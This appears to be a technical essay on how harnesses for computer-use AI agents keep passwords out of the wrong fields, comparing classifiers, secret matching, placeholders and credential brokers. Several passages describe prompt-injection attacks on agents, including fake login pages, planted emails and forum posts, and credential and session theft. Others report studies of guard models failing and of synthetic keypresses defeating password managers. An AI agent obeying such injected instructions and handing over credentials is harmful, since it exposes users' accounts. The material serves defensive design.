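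Word lists always have gaps. In Mozilla's *[False Negative] Password generation is not offered for the New Password field*, the classifier missed a form whose boxes had only grey hint text for labels and whose button read "Activate". Mozilla's *Update new password heuristics model* records developers adding "Créer", "S'inscrire" and "Créer un compte" by hand to help it recognise more French forms. A contributor then warned that the update might have damaged recognition of some Japanese and Chinese forms, because stray characters had got into the keywords. *SSO-Monitor* (2023), a study of "Sign in with" buttons, found the same weakness in keyword searches, since a button can have any wording in any language. The study also searched for the sign-in providers' logos.

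The classifier can also use information from outside the form. Chromium's *[Passwords, Autofill] Allow encoding more input parameters* lets the browser's field models use the type of control, the titles of the buttons, the form's name and the path in the page's address. For the clinic's remote desktop, the harness has only the title of the viewer's window and the pixels inside it, and the image may lack detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns that screenshots below 960 by 540 lose too much detail for the model to identify small elements accurately.

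Earlier steps can show what a field is for when a single screenshot doesn't. If the agent has just typed a username and pressed Tab, the next box probably takes a password. It is difficult to keep the relevant history without storing every screen. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a small model that checks a phone agent's actions before they happen. The model receives at most the three previous steps, plus a running summary of what the user authorised and what the agent has done. In the paper's example, the agent reads a phone number in WhatsApp at step 2 and is about to send money at step 9. The model detects that the recipient is wrong because the summary still contains the number.

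The last clue is the text itself. "14 Mill Lane" is probably an address, and "k7#Vq2!m" probably isn't.

On a fake login page, the attacker chooses the labels, the title and most of the address, and can avoid any word on a known list. But he still has to get the agent to enter a password. In the fake logins that Guo and colleagues built for LoginTrap, both the agent and a classifier could tell from the page that the form was for personal data. A careful attacker would give the agent that information elsewhere, for example by telling it in an earlier email to enter its password in the second box. A classifier given only the current screen would then miss the request.

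### Rules, vision models and second opinions

Hand-written rules are fast, easy to inspect, and independent of the agent's reading of the screen, so they don't repeat its mistakes. But they tend to rely on the missing label, and without it they have little to use except keywords. *Horcrux* (2017), a design for a password manager, came with a program that looked for login forms on websites. The program's strongest indicator was an input with `type=password`, and two of them in one form suggested a registration page. Firefox also prefers the label when there is one. According to a comment in its test code on Searchfox, the classifier doesn't run in one case, apparently when the page declares the field to be for a new password.

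*Screen Recognition* (Zhang, White and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's researchers used a small vision model, which works from pixels, to supply missing labels for people with screen readers. For *TargetFinder*, Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 520 desktop screenshots in which they had marked 37,919 controls by hand. The detectors find buttons, sliders and text boxes on Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and the web in under 210 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. The clinic's harness could use them to check that a click landed in a text box, but not whether that box takes the password, because `TextInput`, one of the six classes of control, covers both password boxes and other text boxes. To distinguish them, somebody would have to mark up password boxes as a seventh class and retrain the detectors. Such a model doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't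 use them to change its answer, although he can draw a box that looks like something else.

The harness could easily get the agent's own judgement by requiring the model to declare, with each typing request, whether the text is a secret. In the invoice example, the owner had already told the model that it was. But the declaration would repeat any mistake the agent had made about the field, which is why Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, call this kind of self-check circular.

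A second model can avoid some of this if it receives the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action, but not the agent's reasoning or the pages the agent read earlier. An instruction injected on one of those pages then can't influence the second model. It still reads the same screen as the agent, though, and may misread it in the same way.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested how much a second model helps. They took 40 ordinary desktop tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, and altered the surroundings to create 45 hazardous tasks, for example by adding files that the agent should leave alone. On its own, the agent finished 62.2% of these safely and 37.8% unsafely. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from a different company, reviewed each action using a screenshot and the accessibility tree, unsafe completions fell only to 33.3%,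 a drop of two tasks. The reviewer corrected one unsafe run and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

Gemini had done much better on single actions, judging 79.9% of 324 examples correctly and making no mistakes on ordinary steps, but it did badly on actions from the altered tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead the agent are also hard for the guard to recognise. None of their hazards was specifically an unlabelled password box, which may be easier to spot than an out-of-scope file. Even so, choosing a guard model from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the agent's.

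If a second model in the cloud judges the field, it also receives the screen, including any password visible on it. *CAPED* (2026), a system that hides private content from remote phone agents, rules out asking the remote agent what to protect, because asking would disclose that content. A field classifier following this principle has to run on the user's own machine, which limits its size.

### What the nearest tests measured

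No published test measures the task of deciding, before an agent types, whether an unlabelled field takes a secret. Researchers have measured several related tasks, and the results vary widely.

Recognising a whole login page seems fairly easy. *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing Defense* (2025) reports a test on 103 web pages in which the algorithm found all 67 login and sign-up pages and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 36. Many of the pages came from famous sites, and even with no misses in 67 pages, the true miss rate could be about 4%. Petrukha, Stulova and Kryvoblotskyi (2024), in *Position Paper*, trained a small model to judge from a screenshot whether a page requires credentials, and it was right on 98.1% of 901 pages. The model was part of a phishing detector for the Mac that used 16% of one processor core and 84 MB of memory on an M1 machine,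 so the computing load isn't an obstacle.

In practice, it may be enough to judge whether the page is a login screen, without identifying the password field. If the harness stops the agent from typing anywhere on a login screen, the receptionist has to enter her username as well as her password, which she would probably do anyway. The 240 address boxes are on other screens, so they are unaffected. This approach works less well on a shop's front page with a search box at the top and a small login form in the corner.

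Firefox's figures come closest to a field-level test. Mozilla says that before the browser had a classifier, it relied on a label that few sites used and missed about 96% of new-password fields. On pages held back for a blind test, the first model found 88.6% of these fields and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. A later version found 90% and wrongly flagged 2.1%. Both versions judged any text box on the page. The developers then restricted the model to boxes that had been password inputs at some point, so its later scores measure how well it separates new passwords from old ones, not how well it finds password boxes.

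The test sets were also small. In Mozilla's *Make improvements to new-password heuristics for accuracy and performance*, the restricted model found every new-password field but wrongly flagged 6.8% of the other fields. Raising its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the false alarms to 2.3%, but the model then found only 91.5% of the new-password fields. The fall in false alarms was only from three fields to one. The developer who suggested the new cut-off warned that the team was now fitting the model to the test set and no longer had a blind measurement.

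Firefox could read each page's HTML. Models that see only pixels do worse, especially on desktops. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could find private information in 4,080 screenshots from agents' tasks. On average, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained any private content 89.0% of the time on Android and 63.3% on PCs. They found the private items themselves only 52.9% of the time on Android and 13.5% on PCs. That test was harder than the harness's task in one respect, because the models had to draw a box around each item, whereas the harness already knows where the agent clicked. But the gap between phones and PCs is a bad sign for the clinic, since Wang and colleagues attribute it to denser desktop screens with more text.

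Liu and colleagues' classifier crops the screenshot around the agent's click and compares the crop with reference images of permitted and forbidden controls. Another part reads the agent's stated reasoning. They simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each of 260 real screenshots from professional software. The classifier caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. In a separate test with plain grey buttons that looked the same whether they were dangerous or not, the image comparison caught none of the dangerous ones. An empty password box is similarly plain, so a classifier of this kind would need a crop wide enough to include the words around the box.

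Guards also score lower on unfamiliar tasks. The guard DeAction reached 84% accuracy on its developers' benchmark. When Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested it on their own benchmark, it reached 58% and caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. A developer should therefore test a field classifier on the applications where the agent will work.

### When most blocks are wrong

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it blocks an action, because agents type in ordinary boxes far more often than in password boxes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of an agent's 1,000 typing actions go to password fields, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It blocks 19 of the 20 password actions and about 29 of the 980 harmless ones, so about 40% of its blocks are right.

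The next table repeats the calculation with two sets of measured rates. Neither set comes from a test on unlabelled password fields, so the table shows only how much the result depends on the rates.

| Rates applied to the same 1,000 actions | Passwords caught, of 20 | Harmless actions blocked, of 980 | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: 95% caught, 3% false alarms | 19 | 29 | 39% |
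| Mozilla, any text box: 90% and 2.1% | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Liu and colleagues: 87.4% and 11.2% | 17 | 110 | 14% |

The false-alarm rate matters most here because it applies to 980 actions, while the catch rate applies to only 20. Passwords are even rarer in the clinic's job, where they make up one entry in 242. With the invented rates, the harness would block about seven of the 241 harmless entries, which is annoying, but failing closed would block all of them.

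### Choosing the threshold

Whether 39% is good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. C_false is the harm from a wrong block. C_miss is the harm from a missed password minus the harm from a correct block, since even a correct block does some harm. The classifier estimates the probability p that the field takes a password.

If the harness blocks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it allows the typing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

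p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

With the same invented costs as before, each refusal costs $1 and a password typed on a fake page costs $2,000. If one password in 100 would go to a fake page, letting a password through costs $20 on average. A correct block still costs $1, so C_miss is $19. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, so the harness should block even when the box is probably harmless.

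| Situation (invented costs) | C_false | C_miss | Block when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy password in a test build | $1 | $0.10 | 91% |
| Both mistakes equally bad | $1 | $1 | 50% |
| Ordinary account, as above | $1 | $19 | 5% |
| Administrator account | $1 | $999 | 0.1% |

At a 5% threshold, a classifier can be well worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong. Over the 1,000 actions, allowing everything would cost $380 (20 × $19) and blocking everything would cost $980. The classifier with the invented rates would cost about $48 ($19 for the missed password and $29 for the wrong blocks).

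Developers of similar classifiers have weighed this trade-off differently. At Firefox, a false alarm meant offering a user a new password in a box where it made no sense, while a miss changed nothing. One developer therefore suggested leaning towards misses, and the team aimed for a false-alarm rate of 2% to 3%. *Command Line Interface Risk Modeling* (2023) describes a model that removes passwords and keys from records of typed commands before engineers see them. Its developers treated catching secrets as five times as important as avoiding false alarms, and wanted to catch at least 99%. When training MobileGrail, Zhang and colleagues penalised failing to block a harmful action twice as heavily as blocking too early, which corresponds to a threshold of one in three by the formula. The trained model stopped 76.2% of violations and intervened too early in 5.2% of cases. With instructions alone,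 the same underlying model stopped 64.5% and intervened too early in 58.6%.

The formula works only if p is a real probability, meaning that about 5% of the boxes that score 5% turn out to take passwords. Many classifiers produce confidence scores that don't meet this condition. *Parallax* (2026) tested a set of safety checks on 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending email. With a text classifier judging every type of action, the checks blocked 18 of the 50. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks, each time labelling the action a prompt injection with a confidence of 1.00. Its training data included the wording of attacks but no ordinary agent actions. Because these scores were already at the maximum, no threshold could separate the 14 actions from real attacks. When a second model judged the troublesome action types instead, the checks blocked none of the 50.

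### Asking instead of deciding

The harness can also ask the user, who usually knows what the box is for. Suppose she would pay ten cents to avoid each question and she answers correctly. Asking is then better than allowing the typing when p × C_miss is more than ten cents, and better than blocking it when (1 − p) × C_false is more than ten cents. For the ordinary account, the harness should allow the typing when p is below about 0.5%, block it when p is above 90%, and ask in between.

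Over the 1,000 actions, asking about the 48 flagged boxes costs about $5 and reduces the total cost from $48 to $24. Most of the remaining cost comes from the one password that the classifier never flagged.

The saving disappears if she stops reading the questions. The flagged boxes include 19 password fields, and each one she approves by mistake costs $19. If she wrongly approves more than about 7% of them, asking becomes more expensive than blocking. A good classifier keeps the questions rare, which helps her keep reading them. Each question should also show the picture of the box and the site's address, because "Allow typing?" alone gives her nothing to check.

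Another limit is that handing a decision to the user doesn't help when the interface is hard for them too, as *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) notes. Most people can recognise a password box, but fewer can recognise a good fake login page, so a user who is asked may approve one.

### Matching the text against known secrets

Another approach is to check the text the agent is about to type. The harness keeps a list of the user's secrets and refuses to type anything that contains one. This works without labels or a screenshot, whatever the agent believes about the field. In the clinic's remote desktop, it would block the receptionist's password but allow the 240 address entries. It would also stop a secret from being typed into an ordinary answer box, as in LayerX's puzzle attack, if the secret was on the list.

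Unlike the dangerous commands that Hermes blocks, passwords follow no pattern, so the harness needs the actual values. It can store each one as a keyed fingerprint instead of plain text. The fingerprint is a scrambled value that the harness can recompute only with a key that the operating system protects. To find a 12-character password in a 300-character message, the harness would fingerprint all 289 stretches of 12 characters and compare each with the stored fingerprint, which takes a computer almost no time.

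The method has several gaps:

- **Secrets that aren't on the list.** A one-time code is new every time. An API key that the agent has just read on a web page won't be there either, nor will a password the agent makes up for a sign-up form.
- **Text that isn't secret but still does harm.** A new password chosen by an attacker won't match anything on the list.
- **Altered or divided text.** The agent can type a password in two halves, one key at a time, or with a space after each letter. Joining up recent keystrokes before comparing them deals with the first two. Nothing deals with every possible alteration, and an attacker can ask for the password backwards.
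- **Short or ordinary secrets.** If the user's PIN is 1984, the harness will refuse to type her year of birth. Leaving short secrets off the list avoids the false alarms and removes the protection.

If the harness blocks only real passwords, a deceived agent can also try several guesses and learn from the refusal which one is right. The harness should therefore stop the task after one or two matches.

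For secrets that aren't on the list, a classifier could estimate from the text alone whether a string looks like a password or key, as the command-line model does. That brings back false alarms, because order numbers and file names can look random too.

*PrivacyGuard* (2026) uses a related method for private data in general. Software on the user's device detects private values and replaces them with placeholders before the remote model sees them. When the agent's command contains a placeholder, a local program puts the real value back. The harness can therefore identify exactly which value it is about to type, however random or ordinary it looks. Agents completed 14 of 16 test runs on a phone with this method. If the software misses a password, however, the model receives it as ordinary text.

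### How Osaurus combines its signals

The Computer Use guide for Osaurus, a Mac application for running AI agents, describes one way to combine several of these signals. The agent works mainly from the accessibility tree and uses an annotated screenshot only when it can't identify an element otherwise. The model proposes one action at a time, and the harness decides whether to allow it.

A classifier sorts each action by its effect. Looking at the screen is a "read" and following a link is a "navigate". Typing is an "edit", which the user can review or undo, and sending, submitting, deleting or buying is "consequential". The classifier can only raise an action's level. A button labelled Delete always counts as consequential, and a button with only an icon counts as at least an edit. The strictest of three settings applies: the user's main setting, her rules for individual apps, or the limit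 for the particular agent.

A field classifier could follow the same principle. If the label marks a password field, the harness refuses, whatever the classifier's estimate. If there is no label and the estimate is high, the harness asks or refuses. An attacker who fools the classifier is then no better off than if there were no classifier. Each added signal can add false alarms, but it doesn't always. When Liu and colleagues blocked clicks flagged by either the image comparison or the agent's stated reasoning, they caught 87.4% of wrong clicks, up from 83.1% with the image comparison alone, and blocked no more correct clicks. When they blocked only clicks flagged by both, the share caught fell to 69.9%.

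Hiding screen text to protect privacy can also make a password field harder to identify. Osaurus keeps screenshots on the Mac unless the user allows them to go to a cloud model, and even then it covers all the text with solid boxes by default. The boxes hide any visible password, but they also hide the word "Password" next to an empty field, which would be a cloud model's best clue for classifying it. The user can choose to cover only text that Osaurus detects as sensitive, though Osaurus warns that the detection isn't perfect.

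The Osaurus guide describes no separate rule for password fields. Some sensitive apps, including Terminal, Keychain Access and password managers, always require the user's approval, but the guide doesn't name browsers among them. This makes little difference on the default setting, because Osaurus asks for approval before every edit and shows the text to be typed. On the "Trusted" setting, only consequential actions need approval, and ordinary edits don't. As documented, an agent could then type a password into a web page without approval, and the user would first learn of it when the agent tried to submit the form, after the page already had the password.

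## Signing in without the agent typing the secret

An agent that is not allowed to type passwords can still use services that require a login. A person can enter the password, ordinary software can insert it, or the agent can start from a session that is already signed in. A service can also give the agent its own key. In each case, it matters who handles the secret and what determines which page receives it.

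### The person takes over

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that worked in a remote browser. When Operator reached a login form, it prompted the user to take control. The user typed the password, submitted the form and handed the browser back. OpenAI said it didn't collect or take screenshots of what users entered while they were in control.

The model could log in by itself. In one test in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), researchers gave it an email address and password for a company that sells DNA and told it to go as far as the upload page, which it reached in all ten attempts. OpenAI ran this test before adding Operator's safeguards, so takeover was a product decision, not a workaround for a model that couldn't log in.

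Takeover is still common. OpenWork tells its users to enter passwords themselves, and OpenAI's cloud browser now collects them through a separate form. Claude's desktop app has a built-in browser where the user can sign in to sites during a task, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*.

When the user types the password, both the site and the computer running the browser receive it. If that computer belongs to the vendor, the keystrokes have to reach the vendor's servers, even if the model never receives them.

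The user also has to trust the harness to stop watching. The harness should stop both taking screenshots and reading the page, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents can read a filled password field through the page's structure. It shouldn't resume either until the login form has gone. If the login fails and the password is still in the box, an agent that resumes may be able to read it.

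A large advantage of takeover is that no software has to identify the password field, so it works even on the clinic's remote desktop. But the receptionist has to be there and judge whether the page is genuine.

### Placeholders

With a placeholder, the model chooses where the password goes without knowing what it is. Browser Use, one of the agent programs in the LoginTrap experiment, has a setting for this called `sensitive_data`. In the invoice task, it would work roughly like this:

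1. The developer stores the owner's password under a name, such as `host_password`.
2. The model receives only the name. At the login form, it asks the harness to type `host_password` in the second box.
3. The harness looks up the name and types the real password.

Using a placeholder keeps the password out of the prompt and the tool call. The password can still reach the model afterwards, through a screenshot of a field that shows its text or through the result of the typing action. For example, a developer who added placeholders to Anthropic's sample code would also have to stop the code from returning the typed text to the model.

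The harness must also restrict where it makes the substitution. Otherwise, an attacker's page can trick the model into outputting `host_password`, and the harness will type the real password there. Browser Use prevents this by letting the developer tie each value to particular sites.

A password can leak even if the harness checks the site before inserting it. Suppose the web host runs its support forum at the same address as its billing page, and an attacker writes a forum post telling the agent to include `host_password` in a reply. The site is correct, so the harness inserts the password and the agent publishes it.

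The harness can close this gap with a role check, by substituting the password only in a field whose label marks it as secret. This is easier than deciding whether to block ordinary typing, because the harness has to judge a field only when it is about to substitute a password. It can therefore refuse every field without that label and still let the agent fill in the address forms. A person can take over for the few logins this blocks.

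Automation companies used similar methods before language models could operate a screen. UiPath's software has a command that types a protected string, which can come from a credential store, into a chosen field. A person picks the field when building the automation, so the software doesn't have to work out what the field is for. These automations can break when a form changes. Microsoft recommends using them for the stable parts of a job and an agent for the parts that change. If the login form is one of the parts that change, the agent again has to choose which field receives the password.

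### Credential brokers

A credential broker also prevents the model from choosing who receives the credential. The password manager 1Password released one for agents, Secure Agentic Autofill, in October 2025. Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, explains that people were giving agents their passwords so that tasks wouldn't stop halfway.

The first version worked with Browserbase, a company that runs remote browsers for agents. When an agent needs a login, 1Password finds the matching one and asks the user for approval. If she approves, 1Password sends the login through an encrypted channel from her device to its extension in the remote browser, and the extension fills in the form. If she has two accounts on the site, she chooses between them. Wang says that the agent and its model never need to see the password.

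1Password for Claude followed in July 2026 and runs on the user's own Mac. Based on the descriptions from 1Password and from Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude*, the invoice task would go as follows:

1. **Pairing.** Before the first use, 1Password checks the code signature of the program that wants access. A code signature is cryptographic proof of who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. If the program is Anthropic's, the owner confirms the connection.
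2. **Request.** Claude asks for a login for the web host and can add a short reason. 1Password treats all of this as unverified, since a deceived agent could write anything. It uses the request only to search for matching logins and to show the owner what Claude asked for.
3. **Approval.** The owner approves the login, picks another or refuses. She confirms with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.
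4. **Filling.** Claude stops reading the page. 1Password fills in the login only if the page matches a website saved with it, then submits the form.
5. **Return.** Claude learns whether the login succeeded. If it failed, 1Password clears the boxes before Claude looks at the page again.

The pause in step 4 matters because Claude's Chrome extension was one of the products that could read a filled password field. 1Password apparently depends on Anthropic's software to carry out that pause.

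1Password's browser extension normally offers to fill in a saved login with a click, and an agent could accept that offer without asking anyone. In 1Password's Agentic Mode, the extension removes its suggestions and notifications from any tab that an agent controls. Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, say that this works even for users who haven't set up the integration, and that it covers some agents besides Claude.

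Some of the publicity is less precise than the technical description. Cohen and Culea write that Claude never sees the vault item, but according to 1Password's security page, Claude receives the title, username and saved websites of each item the user approves. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* reports 1Password's claim that this is the first browser integration to let an agent use credentials without direct access to them. But 1Password had already described its Browserbase integration, released nine months earlier, as keeping credentials from the agent.

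The companies also say that access ends when the task does, but 1Password keeps the approved login encrypted in the extension's memory until Claude signals that it has finished or the browser closes, for up to nine hours. If the signal never comes, the login could stay available to that session for the full nine hours, although only on the websites saved with it.

The design should prevent the phishing theft described in 1Password's SCAM benchmark, because the agent can't take a password from the vault and the fake address wouldn't match. But neither company's documentation reports an independent test of the integration.

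The owner has to trust 1Password's software and, after pairing, Anthropic's desktop app. 1Password acknowledges that it can't protect against malicious software already running under her Mac user account, or control what the website does with a password it has received. Her approval covers only the use of a login, not what Claude does after signing in.

The integration is in beta for Claude's paid plans and supports only logins and one-time codes, not credit cards. Anthropic leaves it off by default for organisations.

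### The right field and the right recipient

A broker must find the password box before it can fill it, so it faces the same recognition problem as a role check. Its mistakes are often less harmful. If a role check misses a custom password box, the agent may type a password there, whereas if a broker misses it, the login fails and the user signs in herself. A broker's more dangerous mistake is filling in a password for the wrong recipient.

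On the web, the broker can compare the page's address with the one saved in the vault. Ordinary software does this reliably, but a language model might not do it at all. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) compared a single agent with a team in which only the Credential Manager agent could see the user's saved logins. A dispatcher passed each task to one of five specialists, such as a shopping or research agent, and the specialists could ask each other for help.

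The user's task was to answer an email and visit the product link in it. The link led to `ebuy.shop`, where the attacker had put a page headed "Amazon Sign In". The heading was meant to fool the team's shopping agent into asking the Credential Manager for the Amazon login. An attack counted as a full success only if the user's real username and password both reached the attacker's server.

Malla and Siby ran the attack 288 times on four models. They used the agents' normal instructions in a third of the runs, added security warnings in another third, and had the agents plan their steps in the rest. The table combines all three conditions.

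| Model | Single agent gave away the login | Team gave away the login |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |

Putting one agent in charge of the credentials therefore didn't protect them. It made little difference for three of the models, because nearly every run failed either way, and it made things much worse for GPT-5.4. Malla and Siby suggest that the agents lost the warning signs as they passed the task along. A task that began with a stranger's link reached the Credential Manager as a colleague's request for the Amazon password.

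The security warnings helped some of the teams. They cut the share of runs in which the team gave away the login from 92% to 58% for GPT-5.4 and from 100% to 75% for GPT-5.2. The rates for teams running on the Claude models barely changed. In every run, the agent reached the fake page because the user had asked it to follow the link, so these rates don't show how often an agent would get there by itself. All four models are also several releases old.

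In only five runs, the agents noticed that the page's heading and address didn't match, looked for a login saved for `ebuy.shop`, and found none. In three of those runs, they then looked up the Amazon login and submitted it. A broker with a fixed rule would have stopped when it found no match, but the Credential Manager was another language model, which could read the passwords and be persuaded to use them.

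Malla and Siby conclude that systems like these need fixed controls outside the model. Comparing the address is one such control, and this experiment is a good reason to use it.

### When the recipient is a desktop application

Outside the browser, the password manager may have no web address to compare, so it has to identify the application that will receive the password. How well it can do this depends on the operating system.

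*Vault Raider*, a study by Infantino, Ali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, tested this on five password managers: 1Password, Keeper, LastPass, KeePassXC and MacPass. The researchers wrote a malicious application that sent synthetic key presses to trigger each manager and captured the passwords in hidden text boxes. On the Mac, they assumed that the user had granted the application the Accessibility permission, which about 20 of the 100 most popular free apps in the App Store request. On Windows, the application needed no special permission. The managers were running and unlocked, and the researchers used test accounts with fake logins.

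The attacks extracted logins from all five managers. Most took 3 to 11 seconds per username and password, and the slowest, on KeePassXC for the Mac, took 17. On the Mac and Windows, the application could usually hide the manager's window by covering it or moving it off the screen, so the user would notice nothing. The attacks also worked on Linux, but the window stayed visible.

The managers differed widely in how they checked the receiving application:

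| Password manager | Check on the Mac | Check on Windows |
|---|---|---|
| 1Password | App's identifier, code signature and developer, but not in Quick Access | None |
| Keeper | App's display name | Window title, when the window regains focus |
| LastPass | Not tested | Window title, continuously |
| KeePassXC | App's display name | Window title |
| MacPass | Window title | Not available |

An application can choose its own display name and window title. To collect several passwords from Keeper on the Mac, the malicious app took the name of one trusted program, captured that program's login, and restarted under the name of the next, taking about four seconds per program.

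macOS gives password managers something better to check. In its main autofill feature, 1Password refuses if two running apps have the same identifier or if the target's code signature is missing or invalid. It also compares the identifier with the developer who signed the app, using a list of known developers for popular programs. An attacker can copy a program's name but can't easily sign an app as its developer.

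But 1Password's Quick Access, a search window for finding and filling in logins, didn't check the application receiving the login, even on the Mac. It also accepted synthetic key presses as if the user had made them. The malicious app used Quick Access to take a username and password in 11 seconds, or 15 with a one-time code.

On Windows, 1Password made no check at all. Infantino and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the operating system, because Windows programs don't need a permanent identifier or a signature. 1Password likewise told them that the platform limits the defences it can use. These limits may partly explain why 1Password for Claude, which identifies Claude by its code signature, is available only on the Mac, although 1Password doesn't give a reason.

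The managers also differ in how they enter the password. Some find a suitable text box through the accessibility interface and fill it, while others type the password wherever the keyboard focus is. In the clinic, a manager that types would check the title of the remote-desktop viewer, which is the same at the login screen and the address form, so it would type the password into the address form if the focus were there.

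Infantino and colleagues didn't test AI agents, but an agent on a Mac has the same tools as their malicious app because its harness has the Accessibility permission and sends synthetic key presses. A deceived agent could therefore open Quick Access and copy a password. Agentic Mode wouldn't prevent this because it is a feature of the browser extension. A desktop agent still needs an application rule that keeps it out of password managers, including the windows they open over other programs.

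Approval prompts can also be vulnerable to synthetic key presses, which are generated by software. The prompt that authorises a program to use 1Password's command-line tool accepted them, so a malicious app was able to approve its own request. In about three seconds, it took the user's master password and Secret Key, which together open the vault on another computer. Requiring a fingerprint, as Anthropic describes for 1Password for Claude, is much stronger because a program can't produce one by pressing keys.

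The researchers recommend that 1Password also apply its main checks to Quick Access, and that password managers detect synthetic input. They built Mac and Windows prototypes that detect it by checking where each key press came from. A manager can't reject all synthetic input, because some managers fill in passwords that way and people with disabilities may depend on it. But it could lock the vault and ask for a fingerprint when another program tries to open the vault.

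Keeper and MacPass were working on fixes when the paper appeared, and Keeper paid the researchers a reward. The attacks don't apply directly to passkeys, because signing in with a passkey doesn't put a secret in a text box.

### Stored logins for unattended work

A broker that needs a fingerprint can't log in overnight if no one is there to provide it. For overnight jobs, Microsoft lets companies store logins for the computer-use agents they build in Copilot Studio, its tool for making business agents. Microsoft's example is an agent that signs in to a supplier's website and a desktop accounting system every night, then updates the records.

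Someone at the company stores the credentials in advance, either in Microsoft's Power Platform, which encrypts them, or in Azure Key Vault, a separate service for managing secrets. When the agent needs to sign in, the system supplies the credentials without asking anyone. Microsoft says that the model never sees them and that only authorised agents can use them.

The company has to trust Microsoft's storage and whoever decides which agents to authorise. Several agents can share one login, which is convenient but gives an attacker more ways to reach the account. Microsoft doesn't explain in its announcement how the system finds the password field or checks the recipient. This omission matters more here than with 1Password for Claude, because no person sees the request before the system sends the login.

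The company can review the agent's session afterwards. Microsoft records each action, including which credentials the agent used, and can replay the session from screenshots. These records could contain a password if a page displayed it. Companies can keep the records for between seven days and indefinitely, and can choose to log the actions without the screenshots.

Mitchell (2026), in *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents*, reports on a product that replaces permanent logins with temporary accounts. It creates an account when somebody requests access, limits it to one task and deletes it afterwards, so a stolen password would soon be useless. According to 1Password's own research, 40% of developers leave agents with access to systems or credentials after a task has ended. The product is part of Unified Access, a platform that 1Password (2026) launched in March for companies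 to control and audit the access of employees, software and agents. The product is meant for systems that a company administers itself, so it wouldn't help the invoice owner, who can't create temporary accounts at her web host.

### Imported sessions

The agent can also avoid the login form by starting with a session the user has already opened. When a user first opens the browser in Claude's desktop app, the app offers to import cookies from another browser, such as Chrome or Firefox. These cookies can hold the secrets that keep the user signed in to accounts, so Claude can then use those accounts without anyone entering a password.

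The user can choose which sites to import, but every site starts selected, so she has to clear the ones she doesn't want. Banking, email and sign-in provider sites are labeled and listed first, which makes them easy to find, but a user who clicks straight through imports them all. For the invoice task, the owner needs to import only the web host. If she leaves her email selected, Claude can also reach an account that can reset many of her other passwords. Leaving a sign-in provider selected carries a similar risk, because one session there can open every site that accepts that provider.

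Anthropic warns that anything the user signs in to in this browser remains available to Claude in later sessions on the same computer. It strongly advises against using the browser for financial accounts or medical information. Claude asks for permission before acting on a site for the first time, and Anthropic blocks high-risk sites. Owners of organisation accounts can turn off cookie import.

The agent has no password field to recognise and no password to give to a fake page, but a session secret can leak too. In another of their experiments, Malla and Siby had agents buy a product from a shop whose checkout always failed with a session error. The user had told the agents to look online for a fix. The attacker had planted a forum post with instructions to save the session data in a file and upload it to a "validation" site.

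Depending on the model, the agents uploaded the session data in 32% to 64% of runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the single agent did so in 6% of runs and the team in 58%. With GPT-5.2, the single agent uploaded it more often than the team. The test shop made the theft easier by providing the session data at a web address, so the agents didn't have to extract it from the browser. Even so, the results show that an agent can give away account access without a password appearing anywhere.

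### Unlocking a locked Mac

A Mac's lock screen is also a login form, and Codex can get past it without typing the password if the user has turned on what OpenAI calls locked use. For example, she might start a task from her phone while her Mac is locked at home.

When the user enables the feature, OpenAI installs an authorization plug-in that takes part in the Mac's own unlocking process. When a task needs an app, the plug-in checks that the request belongs to an active, trusted Codex task, then briefly unlocks the Mac. Codex covers every display so that nobody nearby can see the desktop. If anyone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user unlocks it by hand.

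The plug-in works inside the operating system, so it doesn't need to find a password field on the screen. OpenAI says that other apps and local programs can't use the plug-in to unlock the Mac.

The user has to trust the plug-in to judge which tasks are genuine, and she has to protect any phone or computer that can start one. With locked use, anyone who can start Codex tasks from her phone can have an agent work in her apps while she is away, even though the screen is locked. The ban on authenticating as an administrator and her choices about which apps Codex may use still apply.

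### Keys issued to the agent

With all of these methods, the agent uses an account as its owner would, and the website usually can't distinguish the agent from the owner. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes giving the agent its own key for each service. The idea comes from passkeys, which work well for people but normally require a touch or a face scan each time, so an agent can't use them on its own.

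In this design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the keys in secure hardware, such as the chip that stores cryptographic keys in many laptops. The model can't read them. Registration and sign-in would work like this:

1. The authenticator creates a key for one service only.
2. The user reads a plain-language statement, called a mandate, of what the agent may do there and until when. She signs it with her own passkey.
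3. The service stores the agent's public key, with which it can check the agent's signatures, and links it to her account.
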